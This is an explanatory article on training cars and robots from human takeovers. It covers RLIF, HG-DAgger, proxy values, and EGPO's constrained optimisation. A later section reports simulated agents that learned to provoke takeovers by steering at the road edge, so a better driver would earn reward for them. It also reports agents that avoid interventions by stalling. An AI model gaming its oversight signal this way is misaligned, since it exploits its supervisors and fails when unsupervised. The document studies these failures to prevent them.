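# Reinforcement learning from human takeovers as a reward and constraint signal

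## What can a learning agent take from a human takeover?

Reinforcement learning from human takeovers trains a car or robot roughly the way a driving instructor trains a learner. The instructor watches the learner drive and, when something is about to go wrong, takes the wheel, steers for a few seconds and hands it back. Here the learner is a program, called the agent. In a takeover, which many researchers call an "intervention", a person seizes control while the agent is acting. The first time step of a takeover is its onset, and the sequence of human actions during it is the correction.

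An agent that learns to drive by trial and error will crash often, and it is very hard to write a single reward function that covers overtaking, yielding and emergency stops. A human supervisor who can take over prevents the crashes and recognises good driving. Algorithms turn the supervisor's behaviour into training data, but they differ considerably in how much of it they use.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

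In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, observes what follows and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) defines the standard terms. A state describes the situation at one time step, such as a car's speed, its distance from the lane edge and the gap to the car in front. An action is what the agent does in that state, such as setting a steering angle and a pedal position. A policy is the rule that turns states into actions, for example "brake if the gap is under 20 metres". A reward is a number the agent receives after each step, perhaps +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for hitting a traffic cone.

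The agent aims for a high return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones discounted, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so the quicker of two routes home has the higher return.

The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterward. At a red light, Q(brake) should be higher than Q(keep speed), even though braking earns no immediate reward, because keeping speed leads to a collision a few steps later. An agent with accurate Q-values can simply pick the action with the highest Q-value.

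Temporal-difference (TD) learning estimates such values without waiting for the trip to end. Sutton and Barto, in the textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning*, explain it with a drive home from the office. The driver leaves at six and expects to need 30 minutes. Five minutes later, at the car, it is raining, and the driver now expects another 35 minutes, which makes 40 in all. There is no need to get home before concluding that 30 was too low. TD learning moves the first estimate towards 40 at once, and with a step size of one half it becomes 35. For Q-values the rule is

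Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where s′ is the next state, η is the step size and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. A crash first lowers the value of the action just before impact, and later updates lower the values of the actions that led there.

The update uses a state, an action, a reward and a next state, regardless of who chose the action. This allows off-policy learning, in which an agent learns about one policy from data that another policy produced. For example, the agent can improve its estimate for braking at a red light from a step on which the instructor braked. Off-policy methods usually keep past transitions (s, a, r, s′) in a replay buffer and train on random batches drawn from it, so one near miss with a cyclist can contribute to many updates. However, Murphy warns that values can grow without bound when an algorithm combines off-policy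 data, a neural network and estimates built on other estimates, and TD learning from takeovers with neural networks combines all three.

### Two drivers, one record

Let I equal 1 while the human has control and 0 otherwise. The agent action is what the agent proposes, the human action is what the person does instead, and the executed action is whichever of the two reaches the environment:

a = I · a_human + (1 − I) · a_agent

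*Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022) uses this formula for a simulated car. The formula switches between the two steering commands and never blends them. Physical robots often work the same way. In *Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction* (2026), an installer's takeover completely replaces the robot's command, at ten commands a second.

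A training run with such a switch leaves a record that comes from two policies. Li and colleagues write the mixture as

π_mix(a|s) = π_agent(a|s) · (1 − I(s, a)) + π_human(a|s) · G(s)

where G(s) is the probability that the agent proposes something the human will reject. Suppose that next to a cyclist the agent proposes to hold its lane 80% of the time and to swerve 20% of the time, and that the human rejects every swerve and brakes. The executed actions are then 80% lane-holding, 20% braking and no swerves at all. Values learned from them describe the two drivers together, and they can make the agent look much safer than it would be alone.

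The two halves of the mixture may also differ greatly. *Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning* (2026) describes buffers that contain both steps close to the current policy and corrections that the policy would hardly ever produce. Q-values for unfamiliar actions are often too high, so an agent that only maximises them can choose actions that nobody has tried.

Researchers disagree about what triggers a takeover (I = 1). For Li and colleagues, it depends on the state and the agent action, as if the person had inspected the proposed steering command and refused it. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, object that nobody can check every command of a moving robot before the robot executes it. In their model, the person decides based on a prediction of what the robot will do. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, let the decision depend on the last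 several steps, because people in their pilot study tended to step in after progress had stalled, with no single bad action to identify. An algorithm that attributes a takeover to the agent action at its onset will therefore pick the wrong step if the person was reacting to the past three seconds.

### Blocking an action and learning from the block

A takeover can protect the car without teaching the agent anything about its mistake. Suppose the agent's estimates at a red light are Q(keep speed) = 0.5 and Q(brake) = 0.3. It proposes to keep its speed, and the human brakes. The executed action goes into the buffer, so TD learning updates the value of braking. The value of keeping speed stays at 0.5 because the agent never experienced the result of doing so, although a neural network may shift it slightly by accident. Unless braking turns out to earn more than 0.5, the agent will keep proposing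 to run red lights, and it will run them when it drives alone, even if the human has blocked every earlier attempt.

This gets worse if the software mistakenly stores the agent's action with the outcome of the human's action. If the agent chose to keep speed and the human braked, the data would then show that keeping speed led to a safe stop.

Blocking is still useful as protection during training, and people have used it on programs learning to play Atari games. Another option is to end the episode when danger arises, but Li and colleagues point out that nobody can instantly reset a real car to the start of the road.

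A system that also learns from the block adds a judgement to the record: in this state, this action was wrong. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, do so by training the Q-value of the rejected agent action towards −1 and that of the human action towards +1. At the red light, keeping speed would fall from 0.5 and braking would rise from 0.3, and after a few updates the agent would propose to brake. (Its preferences have then changed because of an interruption, which is exactly what safe interruptibility is meant to rule out.)

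Peng and colleagues set the value of the rejected action directly, rather than giving the action a reward of −1 and learning its value through TD updates. They explain that a TD update needs the next state, which is unknown because the car never carried out the rejected action. Trying the action on a real road to find out is not an option.

### From cloning to human-gated imitation

A supervised run therefore contains four kinds of information:

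- when the human stepped in
- which agent action the human rejected
- what the human did instead
- where the human let the agent continue

The oldest approach uses only the human's own actions. Behavioural cloning trains a policy on expert demonstrations to reproduce the expert's action in each recorded state, for instance by minimising the squared difference between the policy's steering angle and the expert's. This is supervised learning, and it uses no reward or Q-values.

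Its weakness is compounding error. A cloned driver that drifts half a metre towards the kerb is in a state the expert never visited, so it has no example to follow and is likely to drift further. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) states that a policy that errs with probability ε on the expert's states can make up to about T²ε mistakes over T steps on its own. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a drive of 100 steps, that is 10 mistakes in the worst case, compared with 0.1 if mistakes grew linearly.

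Their remedy is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The current policy drives, and the expert labels every state it visits with the action the expert would have taken. DAgger adds these pairs to all the earlier ones and retrains the policy on the whole set, so the training data covers the states the learner itself reaches. The extra cost now grows as uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the rest of the trip if the expert drives from then on. When the expert can recover within a few steps, u is a small constant. When one mistake ruins the rest of the trip, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than for cloning.

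Ross and colleagues tried both methods on a kart-racing game whose track floats in space. The cloned policy did not improve with more laps of data, because the expert's laps were nearly identical and never showed how to recover from a mistake. After 15 rounds of DAgger, each adding one lap of data, the policy never fell off the track.

DAgger is demanding for a human expert. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, calculate that a 30-second task with 20 commands a second leaves 600 states to label, and the person has to imagine an action for each. When the person labels live, the steering wheel may not be connected to anything, or, in a common variant, a weighted coin toss at each step decides whether the car executes the person's action or the learner's. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, argue that drivers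 experience this as lag in the steering and overcorrect, which spoils the labels.

In human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger), the agent drives until the human judges that the car has left the set of safe states. The human then takes over, steers back to safety with uninterrupted control, and lets the agent drive again. Only the steps under human control enter the training set.

Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a real car among simulated parked vehicles. In the first 5,000 samples of test driving, the cloned policy left the road six times and had one collision, the DAgger policy left the road once and had one collision, and the HG-DAgger policy did neither. The result is no more than encouraging, because the test used only five obstacle layouts, and Kelly and colleagues say that so little data limits the statistical significance.

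HG-DAgger discards the agent's own driving because imitation is a form of supervised learning, which needs each state paired with a correct action. The human supplies that action during a takeover. The rest of the time, the only recorded action is the agent's, and copying it would train the agent to keep doing what it already does, including the seconds of drift that led to the takeover.

Mandlekar and colleagues point out that a policy retrained without its own earlier steps can change a lot from one round to the next, and then fail in new situations where no corrections exist. Their method, Intervention Weighted Regression, keeps the agent's steps and samples them and the corrections in equal numbers. Since there are usually fewer corrections than agent steps, each correction gets more weight in training.

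### What each family of methods uses

Later methods use more of the information that HG-DAgger leaves out. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) uses all four kinds. It labels the early part of the agent's driving as good enough, the last stretch before the takeover as bad, and the correction as something to imitate. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) relies mostly on the timing of the takeover, on the grounds that a mistake is easier to notice than to correct well. For example, a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision shows that something went wrong earlier but doesn't demonstrate good driving.

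Other methods keep an ordinary task reward and treat corrections as extra experience. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes one of these, HIL-SERL, a system for robot arms that stores corrections both with its demonstrations and in its replay buffer. According to *OHP-RL* (2026), systems of this kind use takeover data mainly as replay data, so the human's judgement that the agent was wrong doesn't directly affect the policy.

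| Family | When the human stepped in | Rejected agent action | Human action | Steps the human let pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-gated imitation (HG-DAgger) | Not for the policy; helps to set a separate risk threshold | Unused | Target to imitate | Discarded |
| Weighted imitation (Mandlekar and colleagues) | Decides which samples count for more | Unused | Target with a high weight | Target with a low weight |
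| Value constraints (Spencer and colleagues) | Divides good driving from bad | Bad, with the stretch before it | Better than any alternative | Good enough |
| Takeover as reward (Luo and colleagues) | Reward of −1 just before onset | Unused; the penalty goes to the previous, executed action | Experience, not a target | Reward of 0 |
| Proxy values (Peng and colleagues) | Selects the steps to label | Value of −1 | Value of +1 | Pass on the values through TD learning |
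| Replay with a task reward (HIL-SERL) | Unused | Unused | Demonstration and experience | Experience |

Preference learning uses the rejected action in another way. The method in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) pairs the person's correction with the motion the robot had planned from the same position but did not carry out. The robot learns from the comparison, so neither motion needs a numerical score.

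The steps where the human does not take over are the most plentiful data in most runs and the hardest to interpret. Spencer and colleagues assume that a person who does not step in finds the driving good enough. In Korkmaz and Bıyık's more exact version, a person tends to take over when their own action looks better than what they expect from the robot by more than c, the effort of taking over. Not stepping in is therefore decent evidence that the robot is doing well when taking over is easy, but when it is tiring or awkward, the person may just have decided that the mistakes were not worth correcting.

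## Can the takeover itself serve as the reward?

In 2023 Luo and colleagues proposed a simple method called RLIF (reinforcement learning from intervention feedback), in which the agent loses one point at each takeover and nothing else affects its reward. The agent gets no reward for reaching its destination, staying in its lane or fitting a peg into a hole. It can learn about the task only from the moments when a person steps in and from any recordings it starts with.

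### The algorithm

RLIF repeats a short cycle:

1. The agent drives under supervision, and the person may take over several times in one episode.
2. The software gives a reward of −1 to the last transition before each takeover and 0 to every other transition, including the person's own steps.
3. All transitions go into the replay buffer, whoever was driving.
4. An ordinary off-policy algorithm trains on the buffer, and the next round begins.

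Luo and colleagues start the buffer with a small number of recorded demonstrations, also with reward 0. They train with unmodified RLPD, an existing algorithm that combines old recordings with fresh experience. Their simulations ran for 100 rounds of five episodes each.

If the takeover begins at time t, the −1 reward goes to the transition from t−1 to t. This penalizes the action that brought the agent to the state where the person took over, not the rejected action, which was never executed.

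### How the penalty spreads backwards

Suppose a car is heading for a lorry parked in its lane. It is 40 metres away, then 30, then 20, and at 10 metres the person grabs the wheel. Only the step from 20 to 10 metres gets a reward of −1. Assume that the rest of the trip goes well, so that the state at 10 metres is worth 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, a step size of 1 and a policy that always stays in its lane, three rounds of TD updates give these Q-values for staying in lane:

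| Distance to the lorry | Reward | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 30 m | 0 | 0 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| 40 m | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.81 |

Each round carries the penalty one step further back and shrinks it by a tenth. If changing lanes at 40 metres leads to a trip without a takeover, that action is worth 0. Because 0 is higher than −0.81, the agent starts to change lanes early.

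Suppose changing lanes also works at 30 metres but comes too late at 20. Once the agent has learned to change lanes at 30 metres, staying in lane at 40 metres no longer leads to a takeover, so its value returns to 0. Staying in lane at 30 metres keeps its value of −0.9. The penalty therefore ends up on the last decision that could still have prevented the takeover.

HG-DAgger would train the car to copy what the person did at 10 metres, such as braking hard. RLIF can teach the car to avoid reaching that point, even though nobody demonstrated how.

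In practice the discount factor is closer to 1 and the steps are shorter. Luo and colleagues used 0.99 on a robot that received ten commands a second, so a takeover two seconds away still counts for 0.82 of its full weight.

They also tested the idea on a 6-by-6 grid, where they could compute every value exactly, without sampling error. A good policy had to follow one particular route from corner to corner, but the agent's only feedback was the takeovers. After 20 rounds, its values still differed from the true ones, but its actions along the route matched those of the best policy.

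### What the reward leaves open

The car can also avoid the takeover at the lorry by stopping at 40 metres and staying there. Each step earns 0, so standing still is worth 0, the same as a perfect trip. If changing lanes carries even a one-in-ten risk of an immediate takeover, it is worth about −0.1, so standing still is the better choice.

This changes only if the person also takes over for lack of progress. If they lose patience and take over at the end of the tenth step, stopping is worth −0.9⁹, or about −0.39, and changing lanes is again the better choice. RLIF therefore depends on people taking over when the policy is unhelpful as well as when it is dangerous.

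*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) shows this failure in a simulated lunar lander. A simulated supervisor stopped the lander whenever it descended too fast near the ground, and RLIF learned to avoid the stops by staying away from the ground.

Pronovost and colleagues start from the set of all policies that cause as few takeovers as possible. If the supervisor objects to every action except the best one, the set contains a single policy, and avoiding takeovers solves the task. If the supervisor objects to only one action in one state, the set includes almost any policy. They call takeovers informative when all the policies in the set earn nearly the same true reward.

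They also prove that when some policy avoids takeovers completely, RLIF selects the most random such policy if the bonus for randomness is very small. RLPD, like many algorithms of its type, adds this small bonus to keep the agent exploring. RLIF's objective has no term that favors landing over hovering.

RIFT addresses this gap by using the policy the agent had before training, for example one cloned from demonstrations. It penalises departures from that policy, so the agent changes its behaviour mainly where needed to avoid takeovers. In one set of tests, RIFT succeeded in 99% of episodes and RLIF in 62%.

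The starting policy has to contain some knowledge of the task for this to work. Pronovost and colleagues started RIFT from a policy trained only to avoid takeovers. That policy succeeded about half the time, and further training hardly changed its success rate.

The comparison puts RLIF at some disadvantage. The takeovers were emergency stops that ended the episode, so the agent never saw a correction, and a trained policy acted as the supervisor. In Luo and colleagues' version, the buffer also contains corrections and demonstrations, which show the agent at least some useful behaviour.

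In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) kept corrections in the data and still saw the problem. They trained a simulated robot arm to open a cabinet, once with RLIF's original reward alone and once with an added reward for success. The two versions performed similarly for about 3,000 steps, then the one with only the original reward rapidly got worse. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the agent learning to avoid takeovers while having nothing to guide it towards the goal.

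Zhang and colleagues' own method keeps the −1 before each takeover and adds +10 for success. On real robots it also subtracts 0.05 per step, so the robot is penalised for standing still. With their discount factor of 0.97, the reward for a success 75 steps away is still slightly larger than the penalty for one takeover. However, somebody has to define success. On their real robots, they trained a classifier to recognise it, which is the kind of work that RLIF was meant to avoid.

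### A model of when people take over

To test RLIF in simulation, Luo and colleagues needed an artificial supervisor. Theirs has two parts, because a person may judge driving better than they drive. A policy π_exp supplies the corrections. A separate value function Q_ref, which belongs to a possibly better policy π_ref, judges how the agent is doing. The probability of a takeover in state s is

β, if Q_ref(s, π_exp(s)) > Q_ref(s, π(s)) + δ

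1 − β, otherwise

where π is the agent's policy. The threshold δ is the loss that the person tolerates. Suppose that at a junction Q_ref gives 0.8 to the person's action, braking, and 0.5 to the agent's, driving on. With δ = 0.2, the gap of 0.3 is too large, and the person takes over with probability β. Luo and colleagues set β to about 0.95. (Their code used a relative threshold, under which the agent's action had to reach about 97% of the value of the person's.)

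The same formula gives a 5% chance of a takeover at each step when the agent has done nothing wrong. Over 50 steps of faultless driving, the chance of at least one takeover is 92%. These false alarms do little systematic harm because they are equally likely for all acceptable actions. As long as β is above one half, bad actions lead to takeovers more often than good ones, so the agent can learn to tell them apart.

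### The guarantee and its assumptions

Luo and colleagues prove a limit on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best possible one. Let V* be the expected return of the best policy, V_exp that of the person's own driving and V_ref that of the policy by which the person judges. All three refer to the true reward, which the agent never sees. The shortfall is at most

RLIF: min(V* − V_ref, V* − V_exp) + δε / (1 − γ)

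DAgger: V* − V_exp + δε / (1 − γ)

Here ε is the share of states in which the learned policy chooses a different action from the person. For RLIF, ε is the larger of this share and the share in which the learned policy differs from the reference policy. The agent can lose up to δ in a step without triggering a takeover, and it does so in a share ε of the states. The last term is the discounted sum of these losses, δε(1 + γ + γ² + …).

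With V* = 10, V_ref = 9, V_exp = 6, δ = 0.1, ε = 0.2 and γ = 0.99, the last term is 2. RLIF's shortfall is then at most 3 and DAgger's at most 6, and these bounds differ only because the person's judgement is better than their driving.

Luo and colleagues conclude that RLIF is at least as good as DAgger under their assumptions. But the formulas give only upper bounds, and a method with a smaller upper bound doesn't necessarily do better in a particular case.

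A bigger problem is that Luo and colleagues assume the person's own policy would never provoke a takeover, apart from false alarms. This assumption is natural for an expert driver, but much less so for someone who cannot parallel park yet can easily see that the car is about to hit a bumper. Such people are the main reason to prefer RLIF to imitation.

The assumptions are restrictive, since the proof places the learned policy's return within δε/(1 − γ) of both V_ref and V_exp. In the example, that bound is 2, so V_ref and V_exp can differ by at most 4. A person whose judgement is worth 9 and whose driving is worth 1 violates the assumptions, so the guarantee doesn't cover them.

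To test what happens when the assumption fails, Pronovost and colleagues defined takeover rules for the lunar lander that would also have stopped the expert during some or all of its usual descent. RLIF again avoided the ground. RIFT learned to come down more slowly than either the expert or its own starting policy, and it sometimes circled back for another attempt. Supervisors can therefore still teach something when their own flying doesn't meet their standards, but in this test the takeovers alone weren't enough.

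The last term of the bound also allows the agent to stand still. Suppose reaching the goal is worth 1 and the agent's current position has value 0.8 under the reference policy. Waiting one step reduces this to 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.792, and a supervisor with δ = 0.05 ignores a loss of 0.008. The same holds at every later step, so the agent can wait forever and lose all 0.8 without a justified takeover. The bound permits this because even with δ = 0.008 and ε = 1, the last term is 0.008 / 0.01 = 0.8.

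Real people are less patient than the supervisor in this model. In the pilot study by Teegavarapu and colleagues, which covered about 200,000 steps on three simulated tasks, the eight people tended to step in when progress stalled. With supervisors like these, a robot that stands still does get penalized.

Luo and colleagues also show that finding a policy that avoids takeovers requires no more data, in order of magnitude, than learning from the true reward would. Learning takes more data when the person rarely drives into the states that the best policy would visit, so poor drivers slow learning even if they judge perfectly.

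### Simulated tests with good and bad experts

Luo and colleagues compared RLIF with imitation on three standard simulated tasks. In the pen task, a robot hand with 24 degrees of freedom turns a pen to a given orientation, and the score is the percentage of successes. In the walker and hopper tasks, a simple legged robot has to move forward, and a score of 100 matches a reference expert. The experts were trained policies of varying quality. As a control, the researchers also let takeovers happen at random times, so that their timing carried no information.

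| Task | Expert's own level | RLIF | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger | HG-DAgger, random takeovers | Cloning, no takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | about 90% | 88 | 43 | 73 | 74 | 54 |
| Pen | about 40% | 81 | 34 | 60 | 29 | 54 |
| Pen | about 10% | 64 | 28 | 29 | 9 | 54 |
| Walker | about 110% | 109 | 107 | 54 | 113 | 44 |
| Walker | about 70% | 100 | 76 | 45 | 70 | 44 |
| Walker | about 20% | 103 | 19 | 12 | 20 | 44 |
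| Hopper | about 110% | 109 | 94 | 80 | 87 | 65 |
| Hopper | about 40% | 108 | 104 | 41 | 43 | 65 |
| Hopper | about 15% | 108 | 75 | 25 | 24 | 65 |

Unlike HG-DAgger, RLIF held up well as the experts got worse. With a 10% expert on the pen task, RLIF scored 64, while HG-DAgger scored 29, well below the 54 of a policy trained without takeovers. Copying bad corrections apparently undid part of what HG-DAgger had learned from its initial demonstrations.

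RLIF loses one comparison in the table. With the 110% expert on the walker, HG-DAgger with random takeovers scored 113 and RLIF scored 109, although the margins of error overlap. The expert controlled about 85% of the steps in that run, so HG-DAgger had plenty of good examples to learn from.

The random control shows that the timing of takeovers usually matters, most clearly on the walker with a 20% expert, where random timing cut the score from 103 to 19. Timing matters less in some cases, such as the hopper with a 40% expert, where RLIF reached 104 with takeovers at random moments. Even a random takeover penalises only the agent's actions, so the agent may still learn to prefer the actions in the expert's data.

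The initial recordings also contributed to RLIF's results. They were 10 to 50 episodes from high-quality expert datasets, even in the runs where a 10% expert supplied the corrections. The simulated supervisor compares the agent's action only with its own, so an agent that copied the 10% expert exactly would meet its standard in every state, and the penalty alone would give it no reason to do better. On the pen task, RLIF's score of 64 with the worst expert isn't clearly above cloning's 54, since the margins are about 18 and 14 points. On the walker and hopper, RLIF's lead over cloning is far too large to be noise.

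RLIF can tolerate poor control by its supervisor much better than poor judgement. Luo and colleagues worsened the supervisor's judgement by training Q_ref on data from weaker policies. With the 20% expert on the walker, RLIF's score dropped from 103 to 67 with data from a 60% policy and to 34 with data from a 10% policy, which is lower than cloning achieves without any takeovers. With the 110% expert, the score dropped less, from 109 to 86 and 79, though the 79 varied greatly between runs.

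The learning algorithm also made a large difference. Under the same kind of takeovers, RLPD averaged 78 on the pen, 104 on the walker and 109 on the hopper, while IQL, another method for learning from stored data, averaged 43, 38 and 27. In principle any off-policy algorithm can use RLIF's rewards, but the good results come from RLPD, which suits this mixture of data particularly well.

### Tests with people

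In the real-world tests, a person supervised a robot arm and took control by touching a 3D mouse. Cameras on the arm's wrist provided images of the scene, and each attempt lasted at most five seconds. Luo and colleagues started the buffer with five deliberately imperfect demonstrations.

One task was to insert a peg into a matching hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres. After six rounds, or 20 minutes including resets and pauses, the arm succeeded in all 20 test attempts. The other task was to hook a piece of cloth and pull it open, and it is very hard to write a reward function for this. After seven rounds, the arm succeeded in 95% of attempts.

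These results are impressive for so little training, and they show that a real person's takeovers can be informative enough to serve as the reward. But the tests were small, and twenty successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%. The person was also told to step in whenever the arm performed poorly, so the arm would probably have been penalized if it hesitated in front of the hole.

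Later groups have had less success with RLIF. Zhang and colleagues used it for inserting a USB plug, a task much like the peg insertion, and it performed poorly even though they added a reward for success. They suspect that takeovers came late or at the wrong moment because the view was obstructed and the insertion requires precision.

Teegavarapu and colleagues asked four people to supervise six learning methods on two simulated pick-and-place tasks. RLIF failed to learn within the 8,000 steps allowed for one task and the 12,000 for the other. HIL-SERL, which keeps an ordinary task reward, also failed, so the short training budget was probably part of the reason. HG-DAgger learned something in the same number of steps, even though the supervisors' corrections were mediocre.

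These experiments also cast doubt on the simulated supervisor. Teegavarapu and colleagues tried to predict real takeovers with a rule of the same kind, based on how bad the current action is. It caught 45% of them, and only 11% of its alarms were right. A rule that fired at random, as often as people took over, scored 8% on both measures. Their own rule, which fires when progress stalls over several steps, caught 61% of takeovers, and 18% of its alarms were right.

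They then ranked the six learning methods by performance under each type of supervisor. The rule based on progress gave the same ranking as the four people, but the rule based on single actions did not. Luo and colleagues' simulated scores are therefore a weak guide to which method would do best with human supervisors.

### Good judges and poor drivers

RLIF's basic premise is that people notice mistakes more easily than they correct them. Recordings by Teegavarapu and colleagues support the idea that correcting mistakes is hard. The researchers estimated how many steps would remain to the goal after each human action and after the best available one. The human action left about 3.2 times as many steps as the best action during corrections, and about 1.9 times as many during ordinary demonstrations. In 30% of corrections, the robot ended up further from the goal than when the person took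 over.

Under these conditions RLIF has an advantage over imitation. Even if a passenger brakes too hard and steers clumsily, the car can learn to drive smoothly, because it only needs to find a way of driving that the passenger tolerates. A car trained by imitation copies the passenger's driving, so it can surpass the passenger's skill only with good demonstrations from someone else.

However, RLIF makes little use of what the person did. A penalty on the pen task means that a command to the 24-jointed hand was wrong in some way, and the agent has to find a better one by trial and error. A correction, by contrast, shows one alternative. RLIF stores the correction, so the agent can learn where the person's actions led, but a skillful recovery and a clumsy one both receive a reward of 0 if neither leads to another takeover.

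Corrections also have some value even when their quality is poor. The eight participants' actions were better than the robot's in 52% to 70% of the corrected steps, depending on the participant. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that, in simulation, imitating perfect corrections was competitive with the best methods. Zhang and colleagues found that a method that imitates corrections learned fastest on their two easier tasks, where trained policies supplied reliable corrections and people chose only when to use them.

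On arranging boxes, one of their harder tasks, the timing of takeovers seems to have helped beyond what the corrections alone provided. Their method reached 94%. RLIF with a success reward was 44% behind it, and HIL-SERL, which stores the corrections but doesn't explicitly use the timing, was 67% behind.

Korkmaz and Bıyık combine the two kinds of information using their model of when a person steps in, and they report that a handful of takeovers can be enough to learn a policy.

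## Why might an agent provoke takeovers, and how is this prevented?

In RLIF, every step under human control has a reward of 0, so the agent gains nothing from the person's driving. With a task reward, the agent can benefit from that driving. If the car is rewarded for reaching its destination and the person drives the last kilometre, TD learning can pass that reward back to the agent's actions before the takeover. The agent can then score well by driving badly enough that a better driver takes over.

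Suppose that arriving is worth 100 points, with no discounting. A half-trained agent arrives on 60% of its trips when it drives alone, so staying in its lane is worth 60. If it drifts towards the edge of the road, the person takes over and arrives 90% of the time, so drifting is worth 90. The agent therefore learns to drift. These values are correct for a car with a supervisor in it, so the agent needs no intent to deceive, but the same car drives off the road when nobody is there to take over.

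A penalty for takeovers has to exceed 30 points to reverse this choice. For an agent that arrives on only 20% of its trips, the penalty has to exceed 70. The right penalty therefore depends on how well the agent drives, which changes throughout training. If the penalty is far too high, the car stands still again.

### Three agents that learned to misbehave

In *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2021) saw a simulated car learn to provoke takeovers. Their method, EGPO, normally limits how much of the driving the guardian does. When they removed the limit, takeovers became extremely frequent and the agent learned to drive straight at the road boundary. Driving on its own in tests, it never reached the destination, whereas an agent trained with the full method succeeded in 85% of test episodes.

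The same thing happened with a real person in HACO, Li and colleagues' method, which uses no task reward. HACO learns high values for human actions, so the agent can raise its values by making the person drive. Without the part that discourages takeovers, the agent again headed for the boundary and its test success rate was 0%, compared with 83% for the full method. This was a single run, but the result closely matches EGPO's.

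The third case comes from a preliminary experiment in the later work on proxy values, where Peng and colleagues gave the agent a reward of +1 for every step under human control. The agent learned to misbehave constantly so that the person never gave back control, and more human help did not change this. With a discount factor of 0.99, an endless trip under human control earns the maximum possible return, 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

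### How EGPO's guardian works

EGPO's guardian consists of an expert policy and a switch. In the main experiments the expert was a trained policy, not a person, so the software could calculate how likely the expert was to choose any given action. The switch uses this probability, E(a|s), to judge the agent action a:

executed action = a, if E(a|s) ≥ η

executed action = an action drawn from the expert, otherwise

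Suppose an expert driving next to a cyclist would brake with probability 0.3 and accelerate with probability 0.01. With a threshold η of 0.05, the agent may brake but not accelerate. The switch blocks any action the expert is unlikely to take, whether or not it is dangerous.

The agent learns with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard off-policy algorithm, to which EGPO adds a term from conservative Q-learning (CQL). CQL is a method for learning from recordings without overrating untried actions. The Q-values minimise

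β [ average Q(s, a_agent) − average Q(s, a_expert) ] + ½ · average squared TD error

where the averages in brackets cover only the states in which the guardian drove, and β is 3. In those states, the term pushes down the values of the actions that the agent would now choose and pushes up those of the expert's actions. The agent therefore gets some feedback on actions that the guardian blocks. But this term was still active when the agent learned to drive at the boundary, so it doesn't prevent provoked takeovers by itself.

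### A limit on takeovers

The main safeguard is a constraint. Let c_t be 1 on every step under the guardian's control and 0 otherwise. The agent should

maximise E[ Σ γᵗ r_t ] subject to E[ Σ γᵗ c_t ] ≤ C

EGPO sets C to 20, in episodes of up to 1,500 steps. To solve such a problem, the Lagrangian method turns the limit into a price λ, called the multiplier:

max over policies, min over λ ≥ 0, of E[ Σ γᵗ r_t − λ ( Σ γᵗ c_t − C ) ]

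λ rises when the guardian drives more than the limit allows, which raises the agent's penalty for each step under the guardian's control. If takeovers stay below the limit, λ falls towards zero and the agent trains mainly on the task reward.

To estimate which actions lead to takeovers, EGPO trains a second value function, the takeover critic Q_C(s, a), which predicts the discounted number of future steps under the guardian's control. It learns by TD updates with c_t in place of the reward. The policy then favours actions with a high Q(s, a) − λQ_C(s, a), apart from SAC's bonus for randomness.

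In the earlier example, drifting was worth 90 and staying in lane 60. Suppose drifting leads to 15 steps under the guardian's control and staying in lane leads to 5. At λ = 1, drifting still scores higher, 75 to 55. At λ = 4, staying in lane scores higher, 40 to 30. The two score the same at λ = 3, where the preference changes.

### Setting the price

The usual way to update λ is to add a small multiple of the current excess after each round. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that engineers call this integral control and that it tends to overshoot. Because λ keeps rising as long as the agent exceeds the limit, it peaks just as the violations end. It then stays high for a while, falls too far, and the violations return. Stooke and colleagues saw these swings or overshoots in most of their simulated robot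 tasks.

Their remedy is a PID controller, the kind of rule that thermostats and cruise control often use. It adds a proportional term, which responds to the current excess, and a derivative term, which responds to a sudden rise. With δ for the number of steps under the guardian's control minus the limit, the rule is

λ = max(0, K_p δ + K_i · running sum of δ + K_d · latest rise)

In Stooke and colleagues' version, neither the running sum nor the rise can fall below zero. EGPO uses K_p = 5, K_i = 0.01 and K_d = 0.1. Suppose the guardian drives for 30 steps per episode in the first round and 50 in the second. After the second round, δ is 50 − 20 = 30, the running sum is 10 + 30 = 40, and the latest rise is 20. The new price is

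λ = 5 · 30 + 0.01 · 40 + 0.1 · 20 = 150 + 0.4 + 2 = 152.4

If the guardian drives for only 18 steps in the third round, δ is −2 and the running sum is 38. The formula gives −10 + 0.38, which is negative, so λ drops to 0. With these gains, λ works almost like a switch. A single step over the limit makes λ at least 5, which is enough to stop the drifting in the example, while two steps under the limit usually remove the penalty for takeovers. The integral term alone would have reached only 0.4 after the first two rounds.

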